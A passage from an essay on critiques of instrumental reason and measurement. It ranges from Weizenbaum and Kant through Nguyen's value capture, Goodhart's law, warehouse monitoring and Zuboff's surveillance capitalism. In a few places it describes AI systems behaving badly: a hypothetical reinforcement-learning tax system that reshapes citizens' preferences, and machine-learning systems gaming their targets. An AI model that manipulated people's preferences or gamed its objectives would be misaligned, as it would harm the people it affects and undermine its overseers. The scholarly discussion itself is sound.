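That last claim is hard to test. If contented people count as dominated, their contentment can't be evidence against the theory, and Marcuse doesn't offer a good way to tell it from ordinary contentment. Delanty and Harris observe that he rarely discussed particular technologies. They suggest the washing machine as a complicated case, since it freed many women from tedious work and was also a major product of industrial capitalism. Marcuse opposed technocracy, the use of technology for domination, but he did not want to abolish such machines. He thought a different society could make technology more humane.

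### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 to a Jewish family that fled Germany when he was 13. Before joining MIT, he helped to automate cheque processing at the Bank of America. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) explains that ELIZA, the chatbot Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, looked for keywords in a typed sentence and rearranged the sentence using a rule attached to the highest-ranked one. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint containing both might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". ELIZA's best-known script imitated a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions. To Weizenbaum's alarm, users quickly became emotionally involved with the program, and admirers hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy.

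His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) was partly a response to that enthusiasm. He accepts that instrumental reason can make decisions but insists that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Deciding means getting from inputs to a result by a procedure that a programmer can write down. Choosing takes judgement, which can include things outside mathematics, such as emotions, according to Just Tech's short summary of the book. In the loan example, the computer decides when it compares the applicant's 20% with the 15% threshold, but somebody at the lender chose to set that threshold by profit.

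*Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, includes one of Weizenbaum's examples from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel that a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had accepted the military's question about which means to use, when their real disagreement was about what the military was doing at all.

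Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He repeated this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, where he rejected the view, sometimes attributed to him, that computers can't be intelligent. He claimed that a computer would learn from a different kind of life, so its intelligence would remain alien in some human matters. More accurate predictions don't refute him, because he allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in some legal and psychiatric cases, though "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

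The basis of a decision can be objectionable even when the decision is correct, partly because of responsibility. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that nobody would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no grounds on which to challenge it. This is a serious objection to a judge who simply follows a risk score, but requiring the judge to give reasons and answer for them would largely meet it. In psychotherapy, he feared instead that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects. McCarthy couldn't see the objection if the treatment cured people, and Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. The reply shows that a cure can do too much harm, but not that automated therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief.

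The distinction between deciding and choosing also doesn't neatly separate machines from people. A loan officer who applies the manual all day makes many decisions but very few choices. A current language model will discuss at length whether a lender ought to put profit first. Weizenbaum could answer that the model is rearranging what people have said about choosing, without a life in which the choice matters. Either way, the discussion changes nothing for applicants unless somebody at the lender acts on it.

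### Does prediction treat people as mere means?

These writers supply the parts of an argument against systems that predict people:

1. The system serves an end set by someone other than the people it predicts.
2. That end is not open to question within the system.
3. The people appear in the system only as means to the end, or as obstacles to it.
4. So the system treats them as mere means.

The conclusion relies on Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. If the argument were sound, it would condemn even an accurate and unbiased system.

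The first step is often true but has exceptions. A patient who looks up her own risk of heart disease, for example, has chosen the goal herself.

The second is true of a fitted model. The lender's 150 dollars of profit and 850 dollars of loss are inputs, and the arithmetic can't establish whether profit should be the goal. A thermostat can't assess its own setting either, but this does no harm as long as the people in the room can. The step matters only if people around the system have stopped questioning the goal or have lost the power to change it. Weizenbaum thought this was happening, because institutions were coming to depend on systems that their users no longer understood. But a formula can also make a goal explicit. A manager who refused people by instinct never had to say how many good customers were worth losing to avoid a bad one. With a threshold of 15%, the lender commits to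 an answer of between five and six, and outsiders can object to it.

Whether people appear only as means or obstacles, as the third step claims, depends on what the institution counts. The lender's sum left out the applicant's interests, but the lender could put them in. Suppose a loan is worth 350 dollars to a borrower who repays it, and a default costs the borrower 150. The break-even risk p is then where

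(1 − p) × (150 + 350) = p × (850 + 150),

which gives p = 1/3. The applicant with a 20% risk now gets the loan, although the prediction hasn't changed at all.

A follower of Kant may still object that counting a person's interests in a sum is not enough to treat that person as an end, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh those interests. Kant's principle is supposed to limit what may be done to a person however large the gain. This disagreement is real, but it applies to every policy that weighs harms against benefits, including many that involve no prediction about individuals.

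The last step doesn't follow. Anyone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, and the baker uses the customer, but neither wrongs the other because both understand the exchange and can agree to it. In Kant's own example of the wrong kind of use, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The person who lends him the money can't agree to being used this way, because the trick works only on someone who doesn't see it. A lender that openly scores applicants for profit isn't doing what that man does. A shop that used profiles to catch customers when they were too tired to compare prices would come much closer, because its method would depend on their not noticing.

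An applicant whom the lender turns away serves none of the lender's purposes, and so is not being used as a means. The lender does use the 1,000 past borrowers whose files produced the rule, perhaps without asking them. To object on behalf of refused applicants, critics need the other half of Kant's principle, the duty to treat people as ends. It is much less clear what that duty requires of a lender. It can't require a loan for everyone, but it might reasonably require the lender to be honest, give reasons, correct mistakes and accept some limits on what it will do for profit.

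Weizenbaum's own view ends up close to this. In the reply to McCarthy he concedes that a clinical attitude is often necessary, and that surgeons could not cut into a patient without some psychological distance. This qualifies his statement that anyone who treats a person as less than whole dehumanises that person, which, taken literally, would condemn even a bus driver who thinks of passengers as fares. He asks that the surgeon keep some perception of the patient as a whole person, and that nobody push patients into seeing themselves as mere objects. A scoring formula can't perceive anyone as a whole person, so somebody in the institution has to, and needs the authority to overrule the score. Where nobody does, the charge of dehumanisation can be fair. Michigan's unemployment-fraud system comes close, since its victims had to go to court to get its mistakes corrected.

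### Can critics do without instrumental reason?

The Frankfurt School objected to a society in which only means-end reasoning has any authority. It did not deny that everyone needs such reasoning, including people who want to end poverty or stop a predictive system. Horkheimer's earlier essay *End of Reason* describes reason in the modern sense as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends" and calls it indispensable in business and in war.

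That is a claim about history, and the books of the 1940s offer little evidence that could settle it. Since then people have argued about civil rights, abortion and the environment, and these are largely arguments about ends. A defender of Horkheimer could reply that such arguments rarely reach the offices where someone sets a loan threshold. If so, the charge is about particular institutions, and critics have to establish it for each one.

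Usefulness may also be less degrading than Horkheimer and Adorno thought. *The Dialectic of Utility* (Heller, 2025) goes back to G. W. F. Hegel, who saw utility both as a standard for individual action and as a description of a society in which people support one another by being useful. On that view, being a means to someone else's end can be part of a decent life, provided that the usefulness is mutual.

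Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, objected that if all reason is bound up with domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and readers have no grounds for accepting its conclusions. He separated instrumental reason from communicative reason, which people use when they try to reach an understanding by giving reasons that others can accept or dispute. As Delanty and Harris explain, he regarded technology as more or less neutral as long as it is used only to control nature. He saw harm in experts presenting political questions as technical ones, and in technical reasoning displacing discussion in the rest of social life.

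Horkheimer and Adorno have defenders on this point. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) takes seriously their book's stated aim, "to prepare the way for a positive conception of enlightenment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites passages in which Horkheimer still hopes for resistance from individuals and modern art. Their intention seems clear enough, but they say little about what the positive conception would contain.

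Someone who runs a benefits office would learn more from Habermas. The office owes claimants reasons they can dispute, and it has to be willing to change its decision when they are right. Statistical prediction only partly meets this standard. If a lender gives the reason "two hundred out of a thousand people like you defaulted", the applicant can dispute the count or the choice of group. But what the applicant says about his or her own intentions has no bearing on it unless the lender also records such statements and finds that they predict repayment.

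Habermas's tidy division also has problems. Delanty and Harris consider his view of technology as something outside social life thoroughly outdated, because so much communication now takes place on social media. Companies run these platforms and optimise them for their own purposes, so the same system can both carry a discussion and serve an instrumental goal.

### From critical theory to AI

Crawford's term is "governing rationality", and reading it as instrumental reason is an interpretation. The term is closer to Foucault than to Horkheimer. Crawford's critique overlaps with Horkheimer's where she asks what a system optimises and who decided this, but the two differ over the cause. Crawford mostly blames the interests of the companies and states that own AI, so a change of owners might help. For Horkheimer, even well-meaning owners would have a problem if they could reason only about means.

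Berry makes the connection explicit. Weizenbaum disliked the pretence of sympathy in a program that only followed instructions, because users took part in what looked like a real exchange. Berry extends this worry to ChatGPT and similar systems. In Habermas's terms, a chatbot conversation can look like an exchange of reasons while the company behind it pursues an aim it hasn't told the user. Berry adds that the interface hides the many people whose writing and labour made the answers possible. The essay's broader claim, that such tools wear down people's capacity to reason, is weaker because Berry supports it mainly with theory. It needs evidence on whether people who use chatbots get worse at questioning goals.

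Some philosophers regard AI ethics as a continuation of the Frankfurt School's project. In the school's sense, a critical theory diagnoses how some people dominate others and tries to change it. The principles of AI ethics can be read in the same way. Transparency gives loan applicants the power to find out how a lender judged them, privacy gives them control over their records, and justice restrains those who hold power over them. This reading gives a scattered list of principles a common purpose. It also shifts attention from ends to power, so a lender could respect every principle without ever discussing whether its loans do anyone any good.

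Mökander and Schroeder suspect that such principles may even make things worse. Rules for fairness and transparency can correct systems that fail, but they rest on the same belief in calculable procedures that drives rationalisation. Mökander and Schroeder are interested in the harms that arise when a system works "too well", which they illustrate with a thought experiment about tax.

In a hypothetical country, citizens broadly agree that they want less economic inequality. Policymakers express this goal as a number, such as the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same income. They let an AI system adjust tax rates, exemptions and credits, and give it detailed data on how individuals respond. The system uses reinforcement learning, which means that it continuously tries out policies on the population it taxes, observes the results and keeps what improves the number. Parts of this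 already exist in research. In one simulation that the paper cites, taxpayers and a government both learned from experience, and the resulting tax policies produced higher social welfare than standard ones.

Mökander and Schroeder see problems even though nothing has gone wrong in this story and the citizens chose the goal. The system gives no weight to values that nobody wrote into the goal, such as individual freedom. Citizens may stop thinking of tax as something they owe one another. Most troubling, the system can learn to shape what taxpayers want. Science is supposed to supply only means, but a system that changes people's preferences also shapes ends. This considerably strengthens the second step of the mere-means argument, because the system would have changed the preferences of the people who might have questioned its goal.

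Their appeal to Kant is looser. They write that AI-driven tax policy treats people as means, but leave out Kant's "merely". Ordinary taxation also takes people's money for purposes that some of them reject, and few would say that it treats them as mere means. AI-driven policy adds constant experiments and the shaping of preferences. A government that published its experiments and let parliament stop them would treat its citizens more as the baker treats a customer, while one that secretly worked on their attitudes would be more like the false promiser.

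The paper also describes possible benefits. An AI system needs an explicit goal, so politicians would have to state openly how much equality they want and what they would give up for it, and voters could then debate those choices. The paper discusses Sparks and Jayaram, who think automated rules can make people freer because citizens no longer depend on the whim of an individual official. Mökander and Schroeder largely agree, but they point out that officials' discretion and inconsistency have always softened the effect of the law, so enforcing every rule exactly as written might reveal that citizens were never comfortable with the rules.

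## What measurement leaves out and what tracking does to the people tracked

Professionals rarely give up their discretion gladly. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter found that accountants, actuaries and engineers often came to rely on fixed calculations because sceptical outsiders didn't trust their judgement. Porter told the magazine Triple Canopy that, left to themselves, they would have used their expertise flexibly and made exceptions where that seemed necessary. Doctors worked this way until recently, but public engineers often lacked the standing to do so. They justified construction projects with cost-benefit analyses, in which any two experts were supposed to reach the same figure.

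The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives an example in *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. When Congress worried that the National Endowment for the Arts was favouring its friends, it imposed ticket sales as a measure of success that anybody could understand. Favouritism presumably became harder, but ticket sales don't distinguish a striking new play from a safe one, and the people who could tell the difference lost influence. Nguyen accepts that public metrics like this are a powerful tool against corruption, but complains that their users tend to forget the drawbacks.

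Public distrust explains the use of cost-benefit analysis better than it explains the tracking of clicks. A shopping site logs its visitors' movements because logging is cheap and the records help it sell things, not because it needs to win over a suspicious public. Porter himself contrasts the planned counts of governments with the "chaotic counts" that companies now make from transactions as they happen.

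### Written comments and grade averages

Nguyen gives every student essay several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. The comments depend on what the student is trying to do, so Nguyen might discuss prose style with a future journalist and practical uses with a nursing student. The comments can also refer to conversations Nguyen and the student had in class. A dean or an employer would struggle to follow much of this, but everyone understands the grade, and a computer can average it with other grades.

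If an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2, a student with two As and two Cs has the same 3.0 average as a student with four Bs. Their teachers' comments might show that the first writes brilliantly about questions that interest her and barely tries otherwise, while the second is careful but hasn't yet had an idea of his own. An employer could have good reasons to want either one, but couldn't tell them apart by their averages.

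An admissions officer with thousands of applications can sort them by grade average in seconds and discard everyone below a cut-off. Someone must first decide what counts and remove any information that needs explaining. Nguyen calls this decontextualisation and argues that it makes data portable. Even a cleverer metric would therefore lose context. Porter's history gives an older example, the hide, an English unit of land defined as the amount that would support an average family. A hide was larger where the soil was poor, so only someone who knew the district could measure it. Central governments came to prefer the acre because any surveyor could check it, although it is a much poorer guide to what the land is worth.

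In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Nguyen asks which measures a large institution will end up using. He sets aside whether a very subtle science could, in principle, measure a good education.

Language models have weakened part of this argument. In 2024 Nguyen called thousands of written comments "bordering on unusable" for an admissions office, but a model can now read them all and summarise each student in a paragraph. The school still has to rank the applicants, so a person or the model has to decide whether originality matters more than care. The comments would probably change too, because professors who knew that a model was ranking their comments would have every reason to write what it would rank highly. Mounk points out that American letters of recommendation already contain a hidden scale, on which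 recommending a student "strongly" means something different from recommending them "enthusiastically".

Measurement can also remove vagueness that people were relying on. The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Socializing Data* (2022) that democratic politicians often leave an aim unclear so that people who disagree about it can still act together. Public housing could go to the families who need it most or to those most likely to pay the rent. These aims conflict, but many of the same families would get homes under either, so a council can often allocate housing without choosing between them. A machine-learning system needs an exact weight for each aim, which forces politicians to be open about their priorities. Mökander and Schroeder welcomed this openness, while Coyle is more worried about reopening disputes that a compromise had kept quiet. The vagueness seems worth protecting when it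 supports a fair compromise, but much less so when it hides an official's prejudices.

### How a metric replaces a value

An institution that uses a thin measure may still know that it is thin. Nguyen's most original claim is that people can come to want what the measure counts. *Value Capture* (2024) describes this in three steps:

1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming.
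2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified version of those values, usually as a number.
3. They adopt the simple version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's relative went on a European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided walking mattered more than art or friendship, but favored it because it was the only one of the three with a clear score.

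People can use a number without value capture. Someone who counts steps to get healthier may stop every few months to ask whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen considers this a sensible use of a proxy. Capture begins when people stop checking the number against anything else. They can miss the change because they may still describe their values in the same words as before. An academic can sincerely claim to care about truth and still judge each of his own articles by its citation count.

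Nguyen had an experience close to this, described in *The Score* (2026), a book for general readers, and in a separately published excerpt, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*. Nguyen took up philosophy because of large questions about beauty and the meaning of life, then discovered that the profession ranks its departments and journals. The highly ranked journals favored articles on narrow technical questions, so Nguyen wrote those and lost almost all pleasure in the subject. A pastor told Nguyen a similar story. His church kept a leaderboard of baptisms, and he found himself writing crowd-pleasing sermons to climb it.

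It is harder to explain what is wrong with this, since many people buy a Fitbit precisely because they want it to push them. Nguyen once tried to show that value capture violates a person's autonomy, but is now undecided about that. The argument in *Value Capture* is about how well aims fit the people who hold them. People find out which aims suit them by living with an aim for a while, noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjusting it. Nguyen did this with rock climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and trying to climb harder grades taught Nguyen to move well, but after a few years progress stopped and the grades became a torment. Nguyen switched to climbing easier routes as gracefully as possible and enjoyed climbing again. People who adopt a citation count or a university ranking as their own value lose the ability to adjust it in this way, because other people rely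 on the measure being the same for everyone.

This makes a poor fit likely but not certain. Some people will be happy with the standard measure. Nguyen also agrees that some goals, such as raising vaccination rates, are worth pursuing through one fixed number even if it suits nobody perfectly.

How often value capture happens is also unclear, because nobody seems to have measured it. Nguyen calls it common, relying mainly on work by sociologists, anthropologists and historians. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the rankings of American law schools published by US News & World Report. Before the rankings, schools had different missions and applicants had to think about which one they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants simply aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. But employers look at the rankings too, so an ambitious student could aim for a highly ranked school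 without valuing the rankings themselves. The online discussions among applicants that Espeland and Sauder examined can't fully separate the two motives. The United Nations' Human Development Index is stronger evidence. Its compilers published it with prominent warnings that it was a gross simplification, and no money depended on it, but governments still became intensely interested in their rank, though prestige is itself a kind of reward. Together, these cases make it hard to doubt that value capture happens.

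### How value capture differs from Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that the economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. British policymakers had noticed that a measure of the money supply moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity. When they tried to steer both by targeting the money supply, the relationship broke down.

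On this reading, the trouble comes from people targeting a stand-in for the outcome they want. A health service that wants to eliminate smallpox can safely aim for fewer smallpox infections, because that is the outcome it cares about. Davies concludes that people who set targets should choose the outcome itself, even if something related is easier to count. Nguyen would reply that education and art have no such outcome to count.

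Goodhart's law concerns a measure becoming less accurate, while value capture concerns a change in a person's values, and each can occur without the other. A law-school dean who still wants to serve the local poor may recruit students with high test scores only because it raises the school's ranking. The ranking then becomes a worse guide to the school's quality, but the dean's values haven't changed. Value capture can also occur while the measure stays accurate, as when John misses the opera but his step counter still counts his steps correctly.

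Because policymakers still cared about prices, they noticed that their money target had failed. But someone whose values have been replaced has lost the standard that would reveal the failure. A more accurate measure can help with Goodhart's problem, but it could make value capture worse, since a better score is easier to trust.

AI systems are especially exposed to Goodhart's problem. Coyle expects machine-learning systems to game their targets "far more effectively than any bureaucrat ever did". Nguyen once asked researchers building a program to make good art how they had defined "good". They had used Netflix data on hours watched. When Nguyen objected that this might train the program to be addictive, they said they would gladly use a better dataset if anyone could show them one. Value capture would follow if artists began to judge their own work by hours watched.

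### From a scan to a dismissal

Porter observed, in a line Coyle quotes, that methods of quantifying social life work best if the world can be "remade in their image". An Amazon warehouse, the setting of much of Crawford's chapter on labour, comes close to this. Workers in the company's French warehouses carry a scanner and use it whenever they shelve, collect or pack an item. Software turned the scans into indicators of speed, quality and idleness, according to France's data protection authority, which fined Amazon's French warehouse business in December 2023. One indicator recorded an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another flagged any period of ten minutes or more without a scan, and a third flagged gaps of one to ten minutes.

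A worker who scans 2,400 items in eight hours has a rate of 300 an hour. If a jammed conveyor holds her up for 24 minutes the next day, she scans about 2,280 items and her rate falls to 285. The scanner records the pause but not the jam that caused it, so she misses a target of 290 even though she worked exactly as fast as before.

In 2018 a former worker at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US federal agency that hears labour disputes. According to a letter Amazon's lawyer wrote in response, the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals when it was too low, without input from supervisors. In about 13 months, the warehouse had dismissed hundreds of people for missing productivity targets. Amazon has said that supervisors can override the system, and in 2021 it began to average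 idle time over longer periods.

Goodhart's law describes this better than value capture does. Some workers may come to take pride in their rate, but most presumably keep it up because they need the wages, much as the deans chased their ranking. Rewarding speed gives workers a reason to be careless, and the company then needs another indicator, such as the one for scanning too fast, to catch the carelessness. The more basic complaint is that the company has the power to dismiss a worker because of a number, and her explanation counts only if a manager chooses to ask for it.

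### What studies of monitoring have found

Employers mostly justify electronic monitoring by claiming that it makes people work better. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) tested this claim and several others by pooling 63 studies, covering 70 separate groups of people. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, monitoring had an average correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress.

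The correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If an employer monitored half its staff, about 54 in 100 of the monitored workers would be in the more stressed half of the workforce, compared with 46 in 100 of the others. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly lower job satisfaction among monitored workers (−0.10) and slightly more behaviour that harms the employer, such as loafing or wasting resources (0.09). Employers often install monitoring to prevent such behaviour.

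The average effect of monitoring on performance was about zero, but the true effects varied from study to study, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so most of them should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Some schemes probably help. In one field experiment, airline captains saved fuel when they had a specific target to meet. But an employer shouldn't expect monitoring to improve work without a good reason to think its own scheme will help.

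Much of the research is a poor guide to real jobs. In one laboratory experiment, students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. Laboratory studies found no relationship between monitoring and stress, whereas studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. The workplace figure is more relevant to people who have been monitored for years, but most of those studies didn't assign monitoring at random, so the correlation may arise because employers monitor jobs that are already stressful.

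How a monitoring system uses data seems to matter more than whether it collects them. When monitoring came with feedback, it correlated with stress at 0.27 and with job satisfaction at −0.31. Without feedback, neither correlation differed reliably from zero. A correlation of 0.27 would put about 61 in 100 monitored workers in the more stressed half, which is no longer a small effect. Satisfaction was also clearly lower when monitoring was combined with performance targets. A warehouse that shows workers their rate and disciplines them when it is too low resembles these harsher cases. The comparison is loose, however, because half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier and many of the workplace studies took place in call centres.

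Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more transparently and less invasively. They also found no gain in performance from monitoring that had no explicit purpose. The finding on transparency is consistent with the results on feedback if people like to know what their employer records but don't like to be told their score all day.

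### Workers' movements as training data

Employers have traditionally tracked workers to manage them. Companies now also record people at work to train machines to do their jobs. Language models learned to write from text and pictures on the internet, but the internet contains much less about how to grip, lift, squeeze and pour. Robot developers therefore want "egocentric data", video filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task.

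*Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data*, by Eliza McCullough, Tim Newman and Aiha Nguyen (2026), collects examples from that year. A photograph taken in May shows factory workers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu with cameras strapped to their heads. DoorDash pays its couriers to submit videos of tasks. A few startups offer households free services in exchange for footage of the worker performing them. Some of the equipment records more than video, including headsets that pick up brain waves and gloves for the hands. Keystroke logs could serve the same purpose in offices, since they record every step between opening an invoice and paying it.

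McCullough and colleagues object that workers are producing a valuable asset that may be used to replace them, and that the pay for it often falls as more people sign up. They argue for new labour laws, but acknowledge that replacement may be far off. According to an Anthropic report they cite, robots are a cost-effective substitute for people in only 0.3% of job tasks. Investors are betting that this will change, and have been putting about $10 billion a quarter into robotics startups.

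A film of a garment worker's hands preserves the kind of detail that a rate leaves out, including skills she may never have put into words, so Nguyen's criticism of data hardly applies to it. The worker could reasonably complain that the film captures too much of what she knows.

Coyle, drawing on work by Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, explains why it isn't enough to pay workers for each recording, or to pay people for their data in general, as some economists have proposed. Such payments treat a piece of data as one person's property, but data are useful because of what they reveal about other people and things. A film of one person stitching a collar could help a robot do the work of everybody who stitches collars, including people who refused to wear the camera. The platform that inferred users' sexual orientation from what other users had disclosed raised the same problem, because one person's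 consent to share data can't cover the other people those data affect.

### Whether richer data would help

In a short reply to Nguyen, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes argues that data lose their context only if "data" means something collected from many people in many settings. He says the nuance returns when we look closely at one person in one setting. He suggests collecting all types of data and looking for patterns instead of sorting people into classes.

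A diabetic who records her meals, sleep and blood sugar for a year can learn things about her own body that she couldn't learn from an average. Because she doesn't need to compare herself with anyone, she can record whatever she likes in any form that suits her. An admissions office or a warehouse does need to compare people, so it has to decide which details count for everybody.

Downes's remedy also requires much more tracking. Amazon could film the aisle to find out that a jammed conveyor caused the worker's slow hour, but then it would also have film of her stretching, talking to a colleague and rubbing her back. Critics who say both that data are too thin and that surveillance is too intrusive have to accept that fixing one problem can make the other worse. In a case like this, a manager could instead ask her what happened, though that takes some time and requires trusting her answer.

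### Numbers that expose injustice

Trusting people's judgment has its own dangers. Porter warns in the Triple Canopy interview against idealising a welfare office where a few officials decide who is needy. The officials may respond to the suffering of people close to them, but such a system is especially bad for anyone they see as different, even if they bear no ill will. A rule that ignores most of a claimant's life also ignores details, such as his accent, that could bias an official against him.

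Some injustices can be seen only in aggregate data. In a company where forty managers each set their own team's pay, every manager may have a plausible reason for every salary, and no employee sees enough payslips to notice that men in a given grade earn 41,000 pounds on average and women 38,000. Since 2017 Britain has required employers with at least 250 staff to publish the difference between men's and women's pay. Audits of algorithms can also reveal patterns that no single person's file would show. Researchers compared how sick Black and white patients were when the health-care system described earlier gave them the same score, and found that it was underestimating Black patients' needs.

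Davies used to make a version of this point to people who favoured affirmative action but opposed quotas. Davies asked how a university could claim to care if it never measured whom it admitted, or if it measured but never acted on the result, and how acting on the result would differ from a quota. Davies admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since a university could investigate a worrying figure without committing itself to a particular number. But it does show how hard it is to pursue fairness in a large institution without statistics.

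Mounk adds that critics should compare a measure with whatever would replace it. He accepts that the SAT, the American university entrance test, disadvantages some ethnic and social groups, but says that the alternatives do so more. Rich parents can pay for help with a personal statement, or for a volunteering trip to write about. In WNYC Studios' *The Danger of Keeping Score*, Nguyen concedes that rankings help applicants who lack connections. Applicants from families full of lawyers could ask around about law schools, but Nguyen, an immigrant's child with no connections, could not. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), a published response to *The Limits of Data*, argues that equal treatment under the law needs some arbitrary lines, such as a voting age, even though some 15-year-olds are wiser than some 45-year-olds.

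When asked in Science Friday's *We're All Being Played By Metrics* (2026) whether metrics can correct biased judgement, Nguyen agreed that they offer clear and unbiased counts, but added that they miss whatever takes discretion or sensitivity to see. Pay is unusually easy to measure because it is already a number. It is much harder to measure whether a manager takes women's ideas seriously in meetings, and a campaign built around the pay gap may neglect this.

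The same narrowing affects people who choose their own numbers. Nguyen once joined colleagues in the humanities who were defending their departments against budget cuts. They needed demands that the university's leaders would understand and that later representatives could track. *Value Capture* gives a slightly fictionalised version of their targets: 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour among the staff. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but the group had no way of tracking either. Published pay gaps are also subject to Goodhart's law. The British figure compares the pay of all the men in a company with that of all the women, so a company whose low-paid cleaners are mostly women could shrink its gap by outsourcing the cleaning, without paying any woman more.

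Workers sometimes have good reason to want their work measured too. Siegel and colleagues list fairer evaluation among the benefits that supporters claim for monitoring, and a worker whose supervisor gives friends the easy shifts may well prefer a published rate. If the supervisor calls her lazy, she can point to her 300 items an hour. But the rate protects her from his dislike only while it is high. If the conveyor jams and her rate falls, she will need a supervisor who is willing to listen to her explanation.

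## The argument that prediction is a form of power

Several critics argue that making or buying forecasts about people is itself a way of gaining power over them. A forecast usually goes to someone other than the person it describes, so an applicant who is refused a loan doesn't see the score the lender used. By contrast, a warehouse worker who misses her target knows that Amazon measured her. The critics disagree about what this power consists of, and a reform that satisfied one of them could fail to address another's objection.

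### Selling forecasts of behaviour

Shoshana Zuboff (2019) makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. She describes a business model that she argues Google invented and Facebook and others adopted. A company records what people do while they use its service, and uses some of the records to improve the service. It uses the rest, which she calls behavioural surplus, to predict what people will do next, and sells the predictions to other businesses. In a later article, Zuboff (2020) names Google's clickthrough rate, which concerns how often people click on an advertisement, as the first such product to succeed worldwide. She argues that competition then pushes companies to collect more records, of more kinds, and finally to influence what people do, because this makes the predictions more likely to come true.

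Two home technologies illustrate the change she describes. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech planned an "Aware Home" full of sensors, whose data would stay on wearable computers that the occupants controlled. The Nest thermostat, a Google product, does many of the same things but sends its data to Google's servers. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer who connected the thermostat to other companies' devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

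Zuboff's example of the last stage, influence, is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players to look for imaginary creatures in real streets and steered them towards restaurants and shops that had paid for this. She calls the resulting power "instrumentarian", because it shapes people's behaviour for other people's ends. It works without threats, since nobody forced players into a café. But players who don't know that the café paid can't agree to being steered there, so the game resembles Kant's false promise more closely than a lender who openly seeks profit does.

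Companies, she writes, discovered that the most predictive data come from intervening in what people do. The statistical reasoning is sound, because the usual way to learn what an advertisement achieves is to compare people who saw it with people who didn't. But a measurable effect can still be small. If 2 viewers in 100 click on a targeted advertisement instead of 1 in 100, the advertiser has doubled its return, but 98 people have still ignored it. She says these companies sell "certainty", which such figures wouldn't support. Experiments are needed to determine how much targeting changes people's decisions.

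Evgeny Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, objects that Shoshana Zuboff mistakes ordinary capitalism for a new kind. His simpler explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, want long-term profits, and that they collect data and influence behaviour when this is profitable. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it, which makes more sense as an attempt to outlast competitors than as a hunt for behavioural data. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to show advertisements, so it doesn't fit Zuboff's division between companies that use data to serve customers and those that use it to steer them. Morozov also finds her explanation circular, because it often amounts to saying that surveillance capitalists act as they do because surveillance capitalism requires it.

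His account covers more companies, and it allows that they might drop targeted advertising once something else, such as cloud computing, is more profitable. But it doesn't refute the claim that an advertising company gains by influencing its users. The dispute matters more for choosing remedies. Zuboff mainly wants new rights for users, including a "right to the future tense". That right would do little for the warehouse worker, whose employer tracks her for reasons unrelated to advertising.

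In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias also doubt that the practice is new, but they trace it to empire. They argue that European colonisers treated land and labour as there for the taking, and that companies now treat the records of daily life the same way. They call this data colonialism. An obvious objection to the comparison is that colonisers killed and enslaved people on a vast scale. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what the taking achieves, not how brutal it is.

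### Acting on profiles instead of people

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, is more worried about institutions that no longer need to deal with people at all than about companies that want people to do particular things. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) uses the term "data behaviourism" for using data alone to predict what people will do, without considering their motives or anything they say about themselves. She calls institutions' use of such predictions to govern "algorithmic governmentality".

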